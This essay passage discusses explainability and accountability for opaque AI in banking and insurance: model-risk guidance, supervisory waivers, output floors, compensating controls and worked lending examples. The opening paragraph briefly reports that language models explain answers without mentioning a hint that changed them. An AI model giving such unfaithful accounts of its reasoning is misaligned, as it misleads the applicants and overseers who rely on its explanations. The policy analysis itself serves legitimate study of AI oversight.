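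The double-standard argument therefore works well against a demand for complete explanations, which no human decision-maker could meet either, but it doesn't excuse false explanations. A loan officer who refused an applicant because her manager wanted a refusal, but cited only the applicant's debt, would be misleading the applicant. Language models do something similar when they explain an answer without mentioning a hint that changed it, so they can fail even the standard that applies to people.

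### Opacity as an excuse

Kroll rejects the idea that some systems are unavoidably inscrutable. He calls it a category error, because it treats responsibility as a matter of how a machine works, when responsibility belongs to the people who chose to use it. If a bank uses a model to assess loan applicants, somebody decided that the model was fit for that purpose and must have had reasons. Outsiders can ask who set the model's requirements, which alternatives the bank rejected, and how the bank knows that the model meets the requirements in practice. They can also measure the model's inputs, outputs and effects.

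One of Kroll's examples is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may go with a high income, but they don't make anyone more likely to repay a loan, and people could easily dress up to game the model. A lender that looked critically at what its model had learned would reject it. Kroll thinks it is malpractice for a company to skip this work and then say that nobody can understand the model.

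His argument doesn't show that anyone can remove structural opacity, because we can know what a bank wanted its model to do without knowing why the model gave one applicant 0.794. His argument is most convincing for systems with a definite purpose. A bank can write down what a loan model must and must not do, then test it, but the developers of a general language model can't list everything it is for, and they have no precise definition of harm to test it against.

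His point about responsibility holds despite both objections. A company that can't explain its model's outputs can still explain why it thought the model was safe to use, and be held responsible for that decision if its evidence was poor. If a bank doesn't know what its model relies on, that is a reason to require more evidence before the bank uses it. Not knowing is also a weak defence if the model then wrongly refuses someone.

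## How bank and insurance supervisors treat models they cannot fully explain

Banks had to justify their models to supervisors long before neural networks became common. They use models to decide who gets a loan, spot fraud and estimate how much capital they need to survive losses. A bad model can hurt depositors and borrowers as well as the bank's owners. Model risk management is the set of rules and practices financial firms use to validate, monitor and limit these models. Supervisors who apply it to opaque AI must either forbid such models or accept them with conditions.

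### From development to monitoring

The main American guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), covers a model's whole life. If a bank replaces a simple handwritten rule for refusing loans with a neural network that estimates the probability of default, the network counts as a model under the guidance. The old rule doesn't count if it has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

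During development, the bank states what the network is for and tests it on loans outside the training data, including some from a later period. Reviewers then normally validate the network before the bank first uses it. They need enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective and enough authority to force changes. They examine the network's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data make sense, and compare its predictions with real outcomes. If it predicts that 40 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 70 do, they look for the cause. Monitoring continues after approval because customers, products and the economy change.

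If a model barely affects the business, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and monitor its performance. A model that drives lending decisions or is used to meet a regulatory requirement needs much closer scrutiny.

### Why a strict rule would exclude deep networks

Reviewers can compare a black-box model's predictions with outcomes as easily as any other model's. Its conceptual soundness is harder to assess, because reviewers can't judge whether a network's assumptions make sense if nobody can say what those assumptions are. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wrote that a black box that a bank's staff don't understand well "does not provide confidence" in its credit ratings.

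Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidance on model risk from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Few of the documents mention explainability, but many of their requirements depend on it. Boards need to understand models well enough to challenge them, documentation has to explain a model's logic, and staff should be able to question results that make no sense.

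A supervisor could read this as requiring the bank to show how the model arrived at each output, which would exclude deep networks. A supervisor who only wanted to know what change would have reversed a refusal could still accept deep networks.

Risk ratings make the problem worse. More complex models get higher ratings, and models with higher ratings are checked more often and more intensively. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that explanations therefore matter most for the models that lack them.

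### Waivers with conditions

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let supervisors accept some opaque models, but only after several checks. Their September 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors, states their own views, not the institution's policy.

The supervisor would first rank uses of AI by risk and set a standard of explanation for each. Lending decisions would rank high, because customers and regulators are likely to ask for reasons and mistakes can be expensive. A bank could try to meet the standard with a readable model or with several explanation methods. If it preferred a complex model, it would have to justify that choice by comparing the model with simpler ones, known as challenger models, under various conditions.

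A complex model that still fell short of the standard could get a waiver if its performance were "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models. The shortfall would also have to be limited, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use was. In return, the bank would have to accept compensating controls:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's outputs stay consistent
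- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter management of its data
- more human oversight
- circuit breakers that halt the model in extreme situations

For uses that could endanger the bank or its customers, the bank would also have to be ready to withdraw the model quickly.

The performance condition is easier to apply than the one about explanations. Suppose the bank compares its network with a readable challenger model on 10,000 past loans. Only the network is right on 500 of them, and only the challenger is right on 450. The network's error rate is half a percentage point lower, but two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. With ten times as many loans and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation for the difference, and the supervisor would only have to decide whether half a point is worth the loss of readability.

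Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that there are no universally accepted measures of whether an explanation is correct or complete. A supervisor who has to judge whether a shortfall in explanation is "limited" therefore cannot measure it against an agreed standard, and will probably rely on a list of questions that the bank must be able to answer.

### What an output floor does

Supervisors treat models that calculate a bank's required capital separately, because the bank benefits when they estimate low risk. Capital is mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. The rules weight the amount of each loan by its risk, and the weighted amounts add up to the bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank can use standard weights or, with its supervisor's approval, calculate weights with its own models. A bank with lower risk-weighted assets needs less capital.

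Basel III, the current international framework, limits this saving with an output floor of 72.5%. If the standard weights give risk-weighted assets of 100 and the bank's model gives 60, the bank must use 72.5. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could set a stricter floor for complex AI models, or allow them only for certain risks and loans. They give no figure, so the 85% below is hypothetical.

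| Figure from the bank's model | Figure the bank must use with a 72.5% floor | Figure the bank must use with an 85% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 72.5 | 85 |
| 80 | 80 | 85 |
| 95 | 95 | 95 |

With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, a figure of 60 would require capital of 4.8. The ordinary floor raises this to 5.8 and the stricter one to 6.8. The floor therefore limits how much a model that underestimates risk can reduce the bank's safety, and nobody needs to understand the model to apply it.

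The stricter floor protects the bank less if the standard weights are too low. If the loans were risky enough to justify a figure of 120, a bank that used 85 would still have too little capital. When the floor determines the capital requirement, capital also stops responding to risk. The bank could replace safe loans with riskier ones in the same standard category, and its model's figure could rise from 60 to 85 without the bank having to hold any more capital.

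Basel III applies its floor to the bank's total risk-weighted assets, so it may not correct a single bad model. Suppose two groups of loans each come to 100 under the standard weights. An opaque model gives 50 for one, and a readable model gives 95 for the other. The total of 145 equals the floor, which is 72.5% of 200, so the floor doesn't raise it. A stricter floor for opaque models would have to apply to their loans separately.

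Floors protect depositors and the financial system, but they do not change which applicants a model refuses or what the bank can tell them.

### Bought models and insurance

Many firms buy their AI from suppliers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had built it. Japan's guidance acknowledges that a firm may have to validate a supplier's model with the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, says a firm must not consider a supplier's model fit for purpose if it doesn't fully understand the model.

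That rule gives suppliers a reason to disclose more, which could reduce the opacity that comes from secrecy. But taken literally, it would exclude every large language model, because even the companies that train these models don't fully understand them.

Insurance supervisors have a wider range of options. In July 2025 their international association, the IAIS, published guidance on AI (summarised by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues). Under the guidance, supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where these affect customers or the insurer's solvency. An insurer could use only simple systems, or use a complex one to challenge and refine a traditional model but not to set prices. It could also use a complex model with explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME, as long as it recognises their limits.

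The IAIS suggests that insurers consider simpler models if the risks are high or the explanation tools are too limited. If they use a highly complex system that they can't explain well enough, they should consider other safeguards and document them. A system that can't be relied on in unfamiliar conditions should fail safely or pass the case to a person. The association is concerned partly for the insurers themselves, because an opaque model could underprice some risks for a long time before anyone noticed.

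Using a complex model only as a challenger to a traditional, readable one is a sensible compromise when mistakes are expensive. If the complex model keeps predicting more claims from some customers than the traditional model does, the insurer can investigate and perhaps add a missing factor. The traditional model still sets the price, so the insurer can explain the price, but the insurer gives up any extra accuracy that it can't build into that model.

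All these approaches assume that complexity may improve performance. In 2023 the Canadian supervisor OSFI and the Global Risk Institute questioned whether complex models always predict better than interpretable ones. Comparisons on tabular data with named variables support that doubt, since the accuracy gap is often small. But this is a better reason to require a comparison with an interpretable model than to ban complex models. Supervisors would then deny waivers to complex models that show no advantage and still allow those that predict better.

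### The American guidance of 2026

The Federal Reserve issued its guidance, SR 26-2, jointly with two other bank regulators on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, the standard American text since 2011. Reviewers can now use measures of interpretability or compare a model with others when it is impractical to judge the model's conceptual soundness from its theory.

Because of the word "or", a bank could compare its network with other models, find that it predicts better, and never examine what it relies on. The comparison would miss any fault the network shares with the other models, such as marking down applicants from certain postcodes.

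Banks also have more freedom to depart from the new guidance than its detail suggests. It says they won't face supervisory criticism for not following it, though regulators can still act against illegal or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them through their own risk management. Banks can draw on fifteen years of supervisory experience when they score loans with a small neural network. They therefore have far less guidance when they use a language model to assess the same applications, although the language model is much harder to explain.

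In its 2026 bulletin *Model Risk Management*, the OCC, which regulates national banks, also withdrew its 2021 handbook on the subject. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues had cited the handbook as a rare example of explicit guidance on explainability. In the handbook, the OCC told banks to decide whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its intended use. The new guidance mentions interpretability only as one possible method of validation. The OCC said in the bulletin that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future".

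### The Financial Stability Board's list

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft list of twelve non-binding practices in June 2026. The list, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers generative AI and agents as well as older models. One practice is for firms to adopt more explainable AI where this is appropriate and feasible, or to consider compensating controls.

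Under the draft, limited explainability might be acceptable for detecting fraud if an opaque model predicts much better, but lending and insurance decisions may need more. The draft's controls resemble those of Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, but it adds stricter limits on what a firm may use the model for. If the controls can't reduce the risk to a level the firm will accept, the firm should consider a more explainable model, even one that performs worse.

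This is an important limit on compensating controls because it recognizes that they can fail. But the draft measures the remaining risk against the firm's own risk appetite. An applicant wrongly denied a loan has no say in that appetite, and the bank may hardly notice the loss.

One respondent, the Spanish outsourcing association AEPROSER, argues instead in its *Response to Consultation* that rules should depend on how much opacity a firm can govern, not on the type of model. It also wants firms to be able to reconstruct a disputed decision from records of the data, the model, its output and the people responsible. A bank could keep such records for a network it can't explain and use them to rerun the decision later. But AEPROSER's answers include no way to measure how much opacity a firm can govern, so a supervisor would still have to judge each firm's controls.

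The final version appeared on 15 October. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), it still lets firms choose between more explainable systems and compensating controls. The main changes concern AI agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should clearly define when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

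### How the rules look from inside a firm

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty people who work with or oversee AI in finance, asking them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed and to explain their rankings. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system must meet before anything else matters. Once a system met them, ease of understanding largely determined whether colleagues would use it.

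The interviews illustrate why producing an explanation isn't enough. A developer at an Asian bank built a credit model that used unusual data, such as how often customers logged in to the bank's app. Business staff couldn't understand its SHAP charts, so the developer had to rewrite them as simple descriptions of how each factor affected the score. According to the developer, the bank's number of credit card customers then grew by 40%. A readable model might have gained as much from the new data, so this growth doesn't show that the bank needed an opaque one.

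Two interviewees' claim that European authorities don't allow black boxes in decision-making is probably too sweeping. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the European Banking Authority as an example of growing acceptance of AI, even in capital calculations, and mention that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning for this purpose. But a bank that believes there is a ban may never apply for permission. An approval that takes years could have much the same effect as a ban, and Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which firms worried that complex models would lead to long approval procedures.

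The sample was small and mostly European, and Evite and colleagues deliberately ran no statistical tests on the rankings. Their study is useful as a record of the reasons people gave, but it can't show how common those reasons are.

### A ban and a waiver for one lender

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a year. If it lent to everyone, 9,000 people would repay and 1,000 would default. Of the 9,000, 500 were born abroad. Under a ban, the lender has to use its best readable model. Under a waiver, it can use an opaque network that makes fewer mistakes overall:

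| Mistake | Readable model | Opaque network |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses someone born abroad who would have repaid | 50 | 150 |
| Refuses someone born in the country who would have repaid | 850 | 550 |
| Lends to someone who defaults | 400 | 300 |

The ban leads to 100 more defaults a year. If each costs the lender 5,000, the lender loses 500,000 a year, and the borrowers who default suffer too. The ban also means that 300 reliable applicants born in the country are refused loans the network would have approved. The waiver avoids these harms, but under it 100 more reliable applicants born abroad are refused loans. A supervisor who looked only at overall performance would approve the network.

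The lender couldn't produce this table from its own records, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Its monitoring would show fewer defaults and nothing else unusual. It could compare refusal rates by birthplace, but a gap wouldn't show whether the refused applicants were riskier.

The lender could find out by lending to a random sample of the 1,400 people the network refuses, half of whom would default. Lending to 5% of them would mean 70 loans and about 35 defaults, at a cost of 175,000. The sample would include only seven or eight reliable applicants born abroad, so the pattern might take several years to emerge. Data on how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders would be cheaper, if the lender could get them.

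Mistakes can also go unnoticed when supervisors ban models that cannot be fully explained. A readable model may be too simple to reflect that a large debt is harmless for some applicants, and the lender won't discover this unless it compares the model with a more complex one. A readable model can also be unfair to a group, but a reviewer can see how many points each postcode adds or subtracts and ask why, without waiting for anyone to default.

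### Controls that fail together

The case for a waiver depends heavily on the compensating controls, and several controls together can be much weaker than they look. Suppose the lender has three controls, each of which misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, only 0.8% of faults get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if 10% of faults come from a weakness in the data that all three rely on, and all three miss those faults, about 10% of faults would get past them, even though each control could still miss only 20% overall.

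A recession could cause this kind of failure. If all the lender's data come from good years, the network underestimates how many people will default when unemployment rises. A challenger trained on the same loans makes the same mistake, and validation on those loans doesn't reveal it. Consistency tests miss it too, because the network gives the same wrong answer every time. The payslips and applications look normal, so the loan officer doesn't notice a problem and the circuit breaker doesn't trip.

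This is a reason for supervisors to ask what each control relies on. It isn't by itself an argument for a ban, because a readable model trained on the same loans would also fail. The Federal Reserve's guidance makes a similar point about groups of models, which can all go wrong at once if they share data, assumptions or methods. Testing the network on loans from an earlier recession would add more protection than another test on recent loans.

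Some controls also depend on having an alternative. If the lender has to withdraw its network quickly, it needs another way to decide the 10,000 applications. The readable challenger is the obvious replacement, but only if the lender has kept it up to date and staff still know how to use it. A lender with a waiver would therefore have to maintain the readable model that a ban would have required, as well as the network and its controls. Unless the network is much better, the lender would save money by using the readable model from the start.
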